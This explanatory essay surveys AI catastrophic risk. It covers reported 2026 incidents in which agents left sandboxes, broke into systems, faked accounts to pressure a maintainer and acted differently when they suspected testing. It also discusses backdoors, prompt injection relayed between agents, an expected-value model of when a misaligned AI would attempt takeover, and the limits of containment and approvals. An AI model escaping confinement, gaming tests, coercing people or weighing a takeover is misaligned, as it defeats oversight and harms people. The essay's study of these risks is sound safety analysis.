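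OpenAI traced part of this behaviour to training. Attempts to cheat by probing the surrounding systems became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model involved, and the training then reinforced them. This closely fits the first step of the argument, and it meets the definition of misalignment whether or not one calls the result the model's "own" goal.

Some of what the agents did can't be explained by chasing a score. Some stopped working on their own tasks to collect access and information that might be useful to the whole group, much as instrumental convergence would predict. Others ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own results but would inform the rest. Wijk and colleagues attribute this partly to a general inclination to help other agents, though many of the volunteers had little left to lose. A few agents refused to take part in the attack, calling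 it unethical. About 95% of the agents were copies of one model, so even agents with the same weights did not always have the same priorities.

These descriptions of motive are less certain than the record of what happened. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words long, so they had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol for much of the reading. Copies of this released OpenAI model made up about 5% of the attackers. The researchers caught it making errors and warned that its accounts of the other agents might be too charitable.

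It made no difference to Hugging Face whose goals these were, because a sandbox or monitor has to stop the same action whatever the reason for it. The distinction matters more to someone deciding what to fix. Developers can fix the tests and the scoring if models cheat only because a test rewards cheating. But if training has given models aims that carry over between tasks, they may just learn from a better test when not to act on those aims.

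The July evidence fits the first explanation better, although that explanation does not account well for the agents' willingness to sacrifice their own scores. Even if it is right, a superintelligence could still be dangerous, because a system that wanted only a high score would have a reason to take control of the scoring and keep anyone from correcting it.

### Other break-ins during tests

A model under test may attack a real system for reasons other than misalignment. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models entered other organisations' systems during tests. Claude had been told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a mistake in the setup had connected it to the real internet. These cases are better evidence of poor confinement than of bad aims. They also appear to be rare, since Anthropic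 searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as severe.

An incident at UK AISI in July is harder to excuse. Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project and created fake accounts to press its maintainer to accept it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people or organisations in 9 of the 43 test runs. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access, and the model ran without the cyber misuse safeguards that Anthropic applies to its general releases.

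Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, then put the model in simulated copies of the situation. It often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were only part of the simulation. But it also frequently attacked in situations where, when the researchers asked it directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people, so the mistaken belief can't be the full explanation. Models from other companies behaved similarly, though the pattern was strongest in Mythos 5.

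After the summer's incidents, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk that misalignment would cause catastrophic harm from "very low" to "low", according to the *System Card* (2026) for its next model.

### Newer models, and the suspicion of being tested

Later models have done much better. OpenAI took the hardest tasks from the July test and added a honeypot, a forbidden target that a model could attack instead of doing its assigned work. *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, without production safeguards, went for the forbidden targets in 56% of the simulated runs. Astra, a more capable model that OpenAI released with limits on its cyber abilities, did so in none, and still solved some of the tasks legitimately. This result shows that a more capable model does not always cheat more.

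Anthropic found a similar improvement in November. Its new model, Mythos 5.2, was less likely to break out in controlled tests (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*). In a sandbox that Anthropic had deliberately weakened, Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5 (Help Net Security, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*).

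A low rate of forbidden attempts can still matter when a developer runs many copies of a model. If a model makes no such attempt in 3,000 independent test runs, its true rate could still be about 1 in 1,000 (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval). At that rate, the formula for many users gives a chance above 99.9% that at least one of 10,000 agents would make an attempt if each were put in one such situation. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in July. One of them set up the main channel through which the others communicated, so the agents were far from independent and a single bad decision could spread.

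A more serious difficulty is that models increasingly suspect that they are being tested. In UK AISI's tests, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). In the worst case, a model would always behave well when it suspects a test. Of 1,000 runs without a violation, only the 40 without suspicion would then show how it behaves when it suspects nothing, and 40 clean runs could not rule out a violation rate of about 7% in that situation. But a model that mentions a possible test does not necessarily act on that suspicion, and the 96% comes from different tests from Anthropic's 3.1%.

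Anthropic has looked inside the model for signs that the suspicion affects what it does. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026), a contributor to the forum LessWrong, discusses the results. In 43% of the transcripts from an automated audit, the model appeared to treat the situation as a test and to let that affect a real choice. The figures for three earlier models were between 32% and 36%. cheema objects that Anthropic gives almost no estimate of how the model's behaviour changed, or even in which direction.

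A model that suspects it is being tested may behave better because it thinks it is being watched, but it may also behave worse. Mythos 5 seems to have treated the idea that its targets were simulated as permission to attack them. Both good and bad results can therefore be misleading. Järviniemi and colleagues still recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence of misalignment, even when a model's reasoning mentions a simulation. This makes sense for a system that will later have real power, because it could mistake real people for simulated ones. Good results are harder to interpret. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they knew they were in a test.

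Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, still judges it very unlikely that the company's models have severe, undetected misalignment that runs through all their behaviour. It bases this on experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately harmful training and the company's own tests. The limitations it lists include that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. They also include that models' abilities and tendencies could change suddenly as they grow, and a superintelligence would be such a change.

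### Would a misaligned AI cooperate?

Even if a superintelligence had the wrong aims, it might find cooperation more useful than conquest. Powerful creatures with different interests often leave each other alone. People could probably wipe out bees, but they need them for pollination. They avoid jellyfish because swimming elsewhere is easier than fighting them, and they hardly think about plankton. A superintelligence might likewise trade with people, keep out of their way or ignore them. If it needed energy, it could invent a better source instead of provoking a war by seizing the power grid.

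This argument depends on how likely a takeover is to succeed and how much the AI values a peaceful arrangement with humans. Suppose full control is worth 1 to the AI, a failed takeover 0, and a peaceful arrangement *s*. If the AI maximises expected value and its chance of a successful takeover is *p*, it will attempt one only when *p* is greater than *s*. If *s* is 0.8, the AI would cooperate when its chance of success is 10% but attempt a takeover when it is 99%.

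People who expect cooperation can reply that intelligence also raises *s*. A system that can invent new energy sources has less need of anyone else's, so peace might be worth 0.995 to it, and even a 99% chance of victory would not justify the attempt. Nobody knows whether *p* or *s* would rise faster. MIRI's near-certainty of disaster is justified only if *p* overtakes *s* for almost any aim a superintelligence might have, or if the system's ordinary activities would kill people without any fight.

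That second possibility is the weak point of the comparison with nature. People have driven many rainforest species to extinction without hostility, because they wanted the land. The bees are safe because pollination is difficult to replace, so the comparison is reassuring only while humans offer something that a superintelligence can't easily supply for itself. At first they would, because people build the chips, run the power stations and repair the machines. Robots that could do this work would remove much of the incentive to preserve humans.

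Even a cooperative superintelligence might take control from people. It might keep them healthy and comfortable, as people keep pets, and see the arrangement as a fair exchange. This would still be a takeover by Christiano's definition if people could no longer overrule it.

External safeguards such as guarded weights, monitoring and a working means of shutdown all lower *p*, so they can make cooperation the system's better choice, as Bostrom's incentives were meant to do. But years of good behaviour under strong safeguards would not prove that it was safe to remove them, because the safeguards would also lead a patient system with the wrong aims to behave well.

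## Can misuse and misalignment be separated?

The two arguments so far differ on whether the danger comes from the user or the AI. In *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, a talk that drew on his research at OpenAI, Richard Ngo (2024) proposed dropping the distinction.

A user has to operate a tool, but can give an agent an aim and leave it to work out the steps. Misusing an agent therefore mostly means telling it to do something harmful. Suppose the flaw-finding model breaks into a hospital's network, collects passwords, hides its traces and resists attempts to remove it. A criminal may have told it to make money, or training may have left it with an aim that nobody chose. Once the attack began, the hospital's engineers would see the same events in either case.

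Much of the technical work on preventing misuse and misalignment overlaps. A developer needs much the same tools to monitor users for signs of crime as to monitor the model for signs of disobedience.

In governance, Ngo thinks it matters more who the actors are. He points out that military programmes have probably built most of the worst biological weapons, though people usually discuss them as something terrorists might build with an open-weight model. The terrorist threat is a reason to keep weights closed. But a hostile state will have capable AI whether or not anyone publishes weights, so a government that fears such a state might want more open models, because defenders can use them. Similarly, a misaligned AI on a single server in the Bahamas is a different problem from one that runs throughout a major military.

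Ngo would replace the categories of misuse and misalignment with the "misaligned coalition", a group of humans and AIs that tries to seize power illegitimately. He argues that outsiders usually don't need to know whether the humans or the AIs are in charge.

This makes sense for anyone who has to stop an attack in progress. It is less useful for preventing one, because identity checks and refusals apply when a user first instructs the model, so they can't stop an attack the model starts by itself.

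### Mixed cases

Some threats, such as AIs with secret loyalties, involve both a guilty person and a misbehaving machine. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) warns that the head of an AI project could build systems that are secretly loyal to him, such as military robots that pass their security tests and later help him take power. The robots would be misaligned from the army's point of view, but they would be doing exactly what the project head trained them to do. Whether this counts as misuse or misalignment depends on whose intentions one takes as the standard.

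Arresting someone who has made AI systems loyal to him might not end the danger, since those systems could pass the loyalty on to later ones they help build. *AI-enabled coups*, a forum post on the same research, notes that the scenarios carry over "like-for-like" to a takeover by AI, and so do many of the remedies. Auditors can look for hidden aims, for example, without knowing who put them there.

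A second case is a backdoor, where somebody secretly adds material to the training data so that the model behaves normally until a particular cue appears in its input. The developer and the users may be honest. Ngo compares this to a model that behaves well during training and later switches to a different aim on its own. In both cases, testers have to find an input that nobody has thought to try.

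Unlike an accidental fault, a planted backdoor has a cue that somebody knows and can choose when to use. This makes it more dangerous, because an accidental fault might show up at a harmless moment. It also means that investigators have a person to find and developers have a reason to check where their data came from.

In the third case, a criminal hides an instruction in a document. One AI agent reads it and passes it to another, which has more access and carries it out. Neither agent needs a harmful goal, and both may be working for honest customers. In jailbreaking, a user words a request so that a model ignores its safeguards. Ngo treats harmful messages between AIs as essentially the same technical problem, except that the input comes from a machine. A defence at the receiving end, such as checking any instruction to transfer data, works regardless of who wrote the message, but closing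 the criminal's account helps only if somebody can trace the instruction back to him.

These cases support Ngo's view on detection, but the origin of the harm still matters because, once the immediate danger is over, someone has to decide whether to remove a person, clean the data or retrain the model.

### Faults that every copy shares

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that misuse and misalignment can have different causes and require different safeguards. The two can interact, but in their view this does not justify treating them as one risk.

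The difference shows when a developer reduces the number of users. In the earlier illustration, going from a million users to a thousand cut the yearly chance of catastrophic misuse from 9.5% to 0.01%. Now suppose that there is a 10% chance that training has left a dangerous fault in the model. Every copy has the same weights, so either all of them have the fault or none do. If they have it, each copy has a 1 in 1,000 chance a year of meeting a situation in which the fault causes a catastrophe. With *N* copies, the chance of at least one catastrophe is

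0.1 × [1 − (1 − 0.001)^*N*]

With one copy for each of a million users, the chance is almost exactly 10%. With a thousand users, it is still 6.3%. If the developer has no customers but runs 10,000 copies for its own research, the chance is again 10%. These figures are invented, but the situation is realistic. The models that broke into Hugging Face were running inside OpenAI, and no customer was involved.

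A developer can remove a shared fault from every copy at once by retraining the model, but retraining won't eliminate malicious people. The difficulty is finding the fault before it does any damage.

Sienicki and Sienicki also warn that failures could become correlated if essential institutions depend on the same models. Using models from several developers would prevent a fault in one from disabling every hospital and bank, but it would also give a criminal more models to try, and he needs only one that will help him. A single, closely guarded model would be harder for him to misuse, but a fault in it could affect every institution that depends on it.

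### Obedience and refusal

Training can also reduce one danger while increasing the other. Friederich argues in *Symbiosis, not alignment, as the goal for liberal democracies* that an AI that always tried to do what its operators wanted would concentrate so much power in their hands that somebody would almost certainly abuse it eventually, with catastrophic results.

*Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) examines in detail the trade-off between preventing misalignment and preventing misuse. A person can't carry out a long and complicated plan with an AI that pursues its own aims, so the most serious kinds of misuse depend on the AI being fairly well aligned with the person misusing it. Many methods for making AI follow human wishes therefore also make it more useful to people who want to do harm. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think that aligning the AI with everyone's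 interests rather than its owner's would avoid this problem in principle, but they note that in practice whoever can retrain the model can replace those aims with their own.

It is hard to have both protections. Suppose, for example, that the flaw-finding model looks after a power company's network and receives an order, sent with an engineer's correct password, to stop work and accept retraining. The sender may be the engineer, who has noticed the model behaving strangely, or a thief who stole the password and wants to retrain the model to cut off the city's electricity.

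A fully obedient model follows orders from a thief as well as from its developers' engineers, so its developers can always correct it, but a thief can also change its behaviour. A model that uses its own judgement may refuse the thief's orders, but it may also refuse an engineer's. For example, such a model might receive 1,000 orders, 10 of them from thieves. If it recognises 9 of the 10 thieves and wrongly refuses 2% of the genuine orders, it obeys one thief and refuses about 20 genuine orders, whereas a fully obedient model would obey all ten thieves.

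A misaligned model has the most reason to refuse the orders that would correct its aims, so the 20 refusals could include every correction that mattered. Twenty refusals may be acceptable if the model makes its mistakes at random, since an engineer can telephone a colleague and try again. But if the model is misaligned, the company would be relying on the same faulty judgement it was trying to correct.

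Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung expect that an AI with superhuman abilities and a stable aim of resisting misuse would usually manage to prevent it. Such an AI would presumably be just as good at resisting its own engineers.

Part of the conflict goes away if the company treats an order to stop differently from an order to retrain. The model could obey any properly signed order to stop, because a thief can do less with a stopped model than with one he controls. An interruption could still be serious for a power company, so it would need another way to run its network. Retraining could require a second person's approval, checked by a separate system. The decision to retrain would then depend on the two people rather than on the model's character.

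Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung concede that their case is speculative and covers only a few training methods. They are more optimistic about social measures such as independent risk assessments, clear liability for harm and less racing between developers, each of which could reduce one danger without increasing the other. They expect social conditions to affect misuse more than they affect a sudden takeover, because misuse depends on who has access, what they want and who is watching them.

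### What experts say about the relative danger

Survey results are inconsistent about which danger is greater. For *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (2021), Clarke, Carlier and Schuett contacted 135 prominent researchers in AI safety and governance in August 2020 and received 75 replies. They asked respondents to suppose that AI had led to an existential catastrophe (roughly, human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential) and to say how likely each of five causes was. The causes were "intentional misuse of AI by one or more actors" (excluding wars that AI had made possible), war, and three that involved AI systems with the wrong aims.

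The median for each of the five scenarios was between 10% and 12.5%. The median respondent gave the three scenarios with misaligned AI 50% in total, but this is hard to compare with misuse, which had only one entry on the list. War is also something that people do deliberately, and the average answers for misuse and war add up to about a third. Respondents had low confidence in their estimates, with a median of 2 on a scale from 0 to 6.

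*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), a much larger survey by the research group AI Impacts, shows how much the wording matters. It reports the answers of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues, 15% of those contacted in October 2023. Of the 1,345 who rated a list of worrying scenarios for the next thirty years, 73% thought that AI "letting dangerous groups make powerful tools", such as engineered viruses, deserved substantial or extreme concern.

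In response to another question, 1,321 respondents gave a median estimate of 5% for the chance that "future AI advances" would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. A separate group of 661 gave a median estimate of 10% for the chance that human "inability to control" advanced AI would cause this outcome. Losing control is only one of the ways AI could cause it, so it can't be more likely than all of them together. Naming a cause seems to have made the outcome easier to imagine. The same effect could explain a difference of a few points between misuse and misalignment in any survey.

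These researchers also thought that taking "actions to attain power" was the least likely of eleven traits for leading AI systems to have by 2043. Some of OpenAI's agents arguably did this in July 2026, when they acquired access that their tasks did not require.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) is the closest thing to a direct comparison since then. The researchers surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries in three rounds between September and November 2025. The experts estimated the chance that each of 24 risks would cause a catastrophe by 2030, for example more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses. After each round, they saw the others' anonymous answers and reasons and could revise their own.

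| Risk | With no new measures | With practical, cost-effective measures |
|---|---|---|
| People using AI for weapons or cyberattacks | 21% | 12% |
| AI misalignment | about 17% | 9% |
| AI with dangerous capabilities, whatever the cause of harm | 21.5% | 12% |

The figure for misuse is slightly higher than the one for misalignment, but the 95% confidence interval for weapons and cyberattacks runs from 15.1% to 27.5%, which includes the misalignment figure. The threshold is also easier for misuse to meet, because a wave of cyberattacks could cost $100 billion without killing anyone. The category of dangerous capabilities covers harm by malicious people, by misaligned systems and by accident, so experts could express worry about either misuse or misalignment there. The experts rated only the risks they knew about, so the figures in different rows may come from different people. Saeri and colleagues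 caution that specialists may be more worried than other people and are not trained forecasters.

The results differ when researchers answer in their own words. In the summer of 2024, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026, *What are AI researchers worried about?*) asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Of the 4,260 AI researchers in their sample, 3,718 answered. Malicious use was the most common answer, at 10.6%, while 4.0% named alignment and control and 3% existential risk. Another 9.9% fell under "misuse", by which O'Donovan and colleagues mean incorrect or inappropriate use, although their sample answer mentions a powerful tool "in the wrong hands". The question did not specify a catastrophe, so many respondents may have been thinking of fraud or fake news. They could also regard misalignment as the worst possible outcome and still worry more about something they saw every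 day.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) covers smaller disasters, which kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage. In May and June 2026, the median expert on its panel gave a 62% chance of such an event by 2050. Forecasters most often expected it to come from cyberattacks or from errors that AI introduced into critical infrastructure, and less often from people deliberately using AI as a weapon. But a criminal or a misaligned agent could carry out a cyberattack, so these answers can't settle the comparison between misuse and misalignment either.

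All these experts answered before the break-in at Hugging Face, and some may have changed their minds since. Even an up-to-date survey would record opinions about events that have never happened, so nobody could check them against a track record. It would also be a poor guide to where to spend money unless it asked which measures would work, which Saeri and colleagues did not. A smaller risk deserves more effort than a larger one if the available safeguards do more to reduce it.

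## Could a superintelligence be confined at all?

*The AGI Containment Problem* (Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy, 2016) explains why developers would want to confine a powerful AI system. Developers should test a system before using it, but testing one that is as intelligent as a person may itself be dangerous. They therefore need a container in which they can test a system safely without knowing its motives or abilities.

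Bostrom's "boxing" can mean isolating the system completely, which would make it useless, or restricting it to a narrow channel for answers, as with the "Oracle AI" of *Thinking inside the box*. A looser design lets the system propose actions, but a person must approve each one that could have serious consequences.

Any answer that is useful to people also influences them. Suppose the flaw-finding model can answer only yes or no. Engineers could ask whether the flaw is in the first half of a program, then whether it is in the first half of what remains, and so on. Each answer halves the possibilities, so twenty answers are enough to pick one line out of a million. The engineers will then change that line, and if the model has the wrong aims, it could have led them to the wrong one. Allowing only yes-or-no answers limits how much the model can tell them but doesn't make those answers true.

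Human approval lets a system do more, but it is expensive. If the model proposed 10,000 repairs a day and each took an engineer five minutes to check, the company would need about 104 engineers working eight-hour days, and would be tempted to check only the repairs that looked risky. The engineers would also have to understand what they were approving, which becomes harder as the model's abilities further exceed theirs.

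How strict the confinement must be depends on the system. *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (2017) distinguishes "heavy" from "light" containment. Heavy containment assumes that a superintelligence could exploit any theoretically possible weakness, so developers need strong theoretical reasons to believe that nothing can get around it. This usually makes the system much slower and less useful. Light containment reduces speed and usefulness less, and includes measures such as stopping a system from accumulating information about its researchers between runs. It helps with less powerful systems but is unlikely to be enough for a superintelligence.

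Perfect confinement would not stop a malicious operator from misusing the answers. An employee who reads the flaw-finding model's reports could sell them to a criminal even if the sandbox worked as intended. A narrow channel may make this easier to hide, because fewer people see the answers.

### The proof that no perfect harm-checker exists

The people containing an AI system would like to know whether a program will harm anyone before they let the system run it. *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) proves that no procedure can answer this correctly for every program.

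Their proof uses the halting problem. Some programs eventually finish, or "halt", and others run forever. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no procedure can tell which will happen for every program and every input. Suppose such a procedure existed. A programmer could then write a program, G, that reads the text of any program and uses the procedure to predict whether that program would halt when given its own text. If the prediction is that it would halt, G runs forever. Otherwise, G halts. When G reads its own text, it does the opposite of what the procedure predicts, so the procedure can't be right about every program.

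Alfonseca and colleagues show that a perfect harm-checker would solve this impossible problem:

1. Assume that a perfect checker exists. Given any program R and any input D, it always finishes and correctly answers whether R will harm people when it runs on D.
2. Take any program T and any input I. Write a new program, HaltHarm, that first runs T on I without affecting the outside world, and then carries out an instruction that harms people.
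3. If T halts, HaltHarm reaches the harmful instruction. If T runs forever, it never does. HaltHarm therefore causes harm exactly when T halts.
4. Give HaltHarm to the checker. If the checker answers "harmful", T halts, and if it answers "harmless", T runs forever.
5. The checker would therefore solve the halting problem for every T and I. Nothing can do that, so the checker cannot exist.

To apply this to containment, Alfonseca and colleagues define a controller that runs a program if and only if the program is harmless. This controller would need the perfect checker, so it can't exist either. They also assume that a superintelligence could run any program that a general-purpose computer can run, and that it could receive any input from the world.

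Because of the words "if, and only if", the theorem rules out only a controller that blocks every harmful program and also allows every harmless one. It doesn't rule out a controller that never runs anything, which would never cause harm.

### What the theorem leaves open

Many popular accounts took the paper to mean that nobody can make a complex AI safe. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, objects that the theorem is about arbitrary programs, not the particular ones engineers work with. No procedure can prove or disprove every mathematical statement, but mathematicians can still prove Pythagoras' theorem. Similarly, anyone can predict the behavior of a program that only prints "I am not dangerous" and stops. Engineers could also build an AI that doesn't run arbitrary programs.

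Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They acknowledge that engineers can prove some programs correct, for example in train scheduling, but only by heavily restricting the programs and their inputs. They argue that a superintelligence could not work on epidemics or poverty under such restrictions. CSER is right about the logic, but its remedy would hinder the flaw-finding model, which mostly writes and runs new programs.

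A cautious checker avoids the theorem in another way, by approving a program only when it has evidence that the program is safe. But it will also reject some safe programs. For any rulebook that never approves an unsafe program, Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, constructs a safe program of about the same length that the rulebook doesn't approve. The program searches for a proof that the rulebook approves it, and does something forbidden if it finds one. A reliable rulebook can't approve such a program, so the search never succeeds and the program never does anything forbidden. A longer rulebook would still fail to approve a slightly longer program of the same kind.

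Some ordinary-looking programs are also impossible to approve at present. One of Pérez-Acle's examples checks the even numbers from 4 upwards and "opens the safe" if it finds one that isn't the sum of two primes. The program is safe only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which nobody has proved. However, Pérez-Acle tested 2.2 million random programs and found that the difficulty was "adversarial rather than typical", so such cases seem to be rare among programs that nobody designed to cause trouble.

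A superintelligence could write as many troublesome programs as it liked, but a cautious checker would only reject them. Alfonseca and colleagues conclude that any practical checker will, at best, have a small but positive error rate. Those errors can all be rejections of harmless programs. The danger is that the checker's owners would grow tired of the rejections and relax the rules.

### Limits on time and memory

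Real systems run for a limited time, while the halting problem concerns programs that may run forever. If a program may run for only an hour, the keepers can run it in a sandbox for an hour and see whether it does anything forbidden. Pérez-Acle proves that any checker that is always right needs, for some programs, about as long as the program is allowed to run. A faster checker must sometimes make a mistake or decline to answer.

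If a program has no time limit, watching it for a while proves little about whether it will ever halt. Alfonseca and colleagues mention a machine with only five internal states that runs for 47,176,870 steps before it halts. Somebody who watched the first 47 million steps might conclude that it would run forever.

Real computers also have limited memory, so in principle a checker could examine every state that a machine can be in. But a machine with *m* bits of memory has 2^*m* states, and even for one megabit that number has about 300,000 digits. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024) proposes building AI systems that must halt within a more manageable limit, such as 2^80 steps, and that have only about 32 possible final states for specialists to examine. Even then, a million computers performing a billion steps a second each would need about 38 years to run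 through 2^80 steps. A system with so few final states also could not write many useful reports.

*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) adds that an exhaustive search can determine whether one fixed, finite system is safe, but no procedure can do so for all possible finite systems. A developer needs to check only its own system, but would have to repeat the search whenever retraining changed it.

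A more serious weakness of time limits is that a program's effects can continue after it stops. In the proof, harm is a single instruction that a checker could recognise. In reality, the program might print the design of a chemical and finish within a minute, and people might be injured a year later when a factory makes it. Running the program in a sandbox first shows only its effects inside the sandbox.

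### Proving that a particular sandbox is secure

Developers can try to show that a program has no way out instead of predicting what it will do. Kang and Kim (2026), in *Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$*, point out that a sandbox replaces a claim about the program with a claim about the monitor that blocks forbidden steps. The monitor works only if every possible path to the outside passes through it, and no number of successful tests can establish that. OpenAI had tested and validated its sandbox, but in July 2026 its agents left it by a path that the monitor did not cover.

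A mathematical proof can cover every path without trying them all. The usual method is to find a property of the sandbox and show that:

- it holds when the sandbox starts
- no step that the program can take will change it
- nothing can escape while it holds.

If all three are true, nothing can escape, however long the program runs. Engineers have verified some real software this way. The method is more promising for a sandbox than for the AI inside it, because the developer can design the sandbox to be small and simple. A superintelligence might find weaknesses much faster than a person, but that gives it no advantage if a correct proof has ruled them out.

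The proof can still fail to protect the real system. Kang and Kim identify four conditions it depends on: the program that checks the proof must work correctly, the mathematical theory must be consistent, the definition of safety must capture what people mean by it, and the real machine must match its mathematical description. Proof-checking programs do have faults. In 2026 the developers of Lean, one such program, fixed four that AI had helped to find. An OpenAI agent had used one of them to prove a false statement.

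Developers can guard against a faulty proof checker by running the same proof through other checkers. It is harder to confirm that a physical computer matches its description in every respect that a superintelligence might exploit. Heavy containment is therefore conceivable, but only to the extent that people understand the machine they have built.

### Luuk's model of approvals

Approvals might be useful even if they only slow a superintelligence down. Luuk (2026), a researcher at the drug company Pfizer, tries to measure this effect in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*. Luuk argues that an AI's effect on the world depends more on what it knows and is allowed to do than on how intelligent it is. Even a brilliant system must test its ideas, and some tests take time.

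In his model, an agent chooses one hypothesis at a time from a list. A fraction *r* of the hypotheses are productive, meaning that testing them leads to progress. An agent with intelligence *b* picks the best hypothesis with probability *b*, and otherwise picks one at random. Its chance of choosing a productive one is therefore *b* + (1 − *b*)*r*. If every test takes the same time, an agent with intelligence *b*₁ makes progress faster than one with intelligence *b*₂ by a factor of

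*M* = [*b*₁ + (1 − *b*₁)*r*] / [*b*₂ + (1 − *b*₂)*r*]

Luuk gives his superintelligent agent an intelligence of 0.9 and his regular agent 0.1. If one hypothesis in ten is productive, *M* is 0.91 / 0.19, or about 4.8. If every hypothesis is productive, both agents progress at the same speed. As *r*, the share of productive hypotheses, approaches zero, random picks almost never succeed and *M* approaches 0.9 / 0.1, so the superintelligent agent can never be more than 9 times as fast.

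That ceiling depends on the chosen numbers, and nobody has measured *b* for a person or a machine. Luuk also tries 0.009 for the weaker agent's intelligence, which gives a ceiling of 100. Both agents also choose from the same list, so the formula ignores the possibility that a superintelligence would think of something nobody else had. It might also invent a test that settles many questions at once. Luuk replies that it would first have to check that the new test works, but he acknowledges that later tests could then be much faster and that his simulation does not include this.

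The simulation hides 100 real hypotheses among 900 dead ends. The agent starts with a tenth of the real ones already confirmed, and can test some of the others only after confirming those they depend on. In the version with approvals, ten hypotheses that open the way to many others need authorisation, which makes testing them take 20 times as long. Luuk ran the simulation 100 times and measured how long the agents took to make all the progress they could. For tasks done entirely on computers, the average results were:

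| | No approvals | Mandatory approvals |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligent agent | 10.5 units of time | 51.5 |
| Regular agent | 90.3 | 146 |
| Advantage of the superintelligent agent | 8.6 times | 2.8 times |

Approvals reduce the superintelligent agent's advantage because it wastes little time on dead ends, so most of its total time is spent waiting. In the physical version, where an ordinary test takes 100 times as long and an approval multiplies that by five, the advantage falls from 8.9 times to 5.5 times.

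These ratios make approvals look more protective than they are. Even with approvals, the superintelligent agent finishes sooner than the regular agent does without them. Approvals also add less time to the superintelligent agent's work (41 units) than to the regular agent's (about 56). They reduce the superintelligent agent's relative lead, but people would still need to use the added 41 units to notice a problem and stop it.

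The main weakness of this model is that an approval is only a delay, which nobody refuses to grant and no agent can avoid. Real approvers can refuse, which would make approvals much stronger. But if a superintelligence could get around approvals while everyone else obeyed them, they would increase its lead. It would finish in 10.5 units, while the regular agent would take 146, or 13.9 times as long. The simulation assumes that approvals would hold a superintelligence, so it can't show whether they would.

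Luuk discusses the objection that every complex system has a flaw that gives access to its most important controls, and that a superintelligence would find it. He concedes that if this is true, restricting what the AI can do will ultimately fail, and the only protection left is to give it the right aims. But he denies that this failure follows from superintelligence alone. The AI would have to find the flaw, obtain the information and access needed to use it, and act before anyone responded. Whether it could depends on how people had built the particular system.

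Luuk recommends approvals that require several people and a physical key, so that persuading one person is not enough. These approvals offer the least protection where everything happens on computers at machine speed, as in some financial transfers, unless somebody adds a physical step. He also expects commercial pressure to remove approvals because they cause delays. A 41-unit wait would be expensive for a company whose competitors had removed their approvals.

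### Rules that a separate device enforces

Human approvers may be too slow for some tasks. In *Governable AI*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025) note that a person needs at least a tenth of a second to begin a physical action, while one processor core can carry out billions of instructions a second. They propose putting a small, predictable program between the AI and the equipment it controls.

In their example of a self-driving car, the AI runs on one device and has no direct connection to the steering or brakes. It sends its commands to a second device, where the program checks them against a set of rules. The program passes on permitted commands and replaces forbidden ones with a safe alternative, which may be to do nothing. If the AI tries to turn the wheel too sharply for the car's speed, the program reduces the angle to the maximum allowed.

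Experts, such as transport specialists, write the rules, and an authority signs them digitally with a secret key stored in a separate chip. The program loads only rules with a valid signature. The system can require several people to sign, so that no one person can change them. The program gives some protection against misuse as well as misalignment, because it blocks forbidden commands whether they come from the AI's mistakes, the AI's hostile aims or a criminal's instructions.

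Wang and colleagues set out to prove that this would work against an AI with "infinite intelligence", complete knowledge of the design and a determination to cause a catastrophe. The proof has four steps:

1. The device checks the signature on the enforcement program, so it runs only the genuine program.
2. The program checks the signature on the rules, so it uses only the genuine rules.
3. The genuine program turns every command into one that satisfies the rules.
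4. Every command that satisfies the rules is acceptable, so every command that reaches the equipment is acceptable.

The proof assumes the fourth step, that people can write rules that cover the foreseeable risks. Wang and colleagues say that whether the rules are complete is outside the scope of their work. People can update the rules, so they don't have to anticipate everything at once. But with a superintelligence, the difficulty is often knowing which actions would be harmful, and the proof assumes that people have already solved this problem.

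The proof also assumes that the AI and the equipment are on separate devices and that the AI can attack only through software and networks. The keys must remain secret, nobody can be able to forge a signature, and two different files must never produce the same digital fingerprint. Wang and colleagues calculate that trying every possible 256-bit key would take about 6 × 10^47 years, even if everyone on Earth contributed a 128-core processor. Guessing is therefore impractical, but an infinitely intelligent AI would look for a faster mathematical method, and the proof assumes that none exists.

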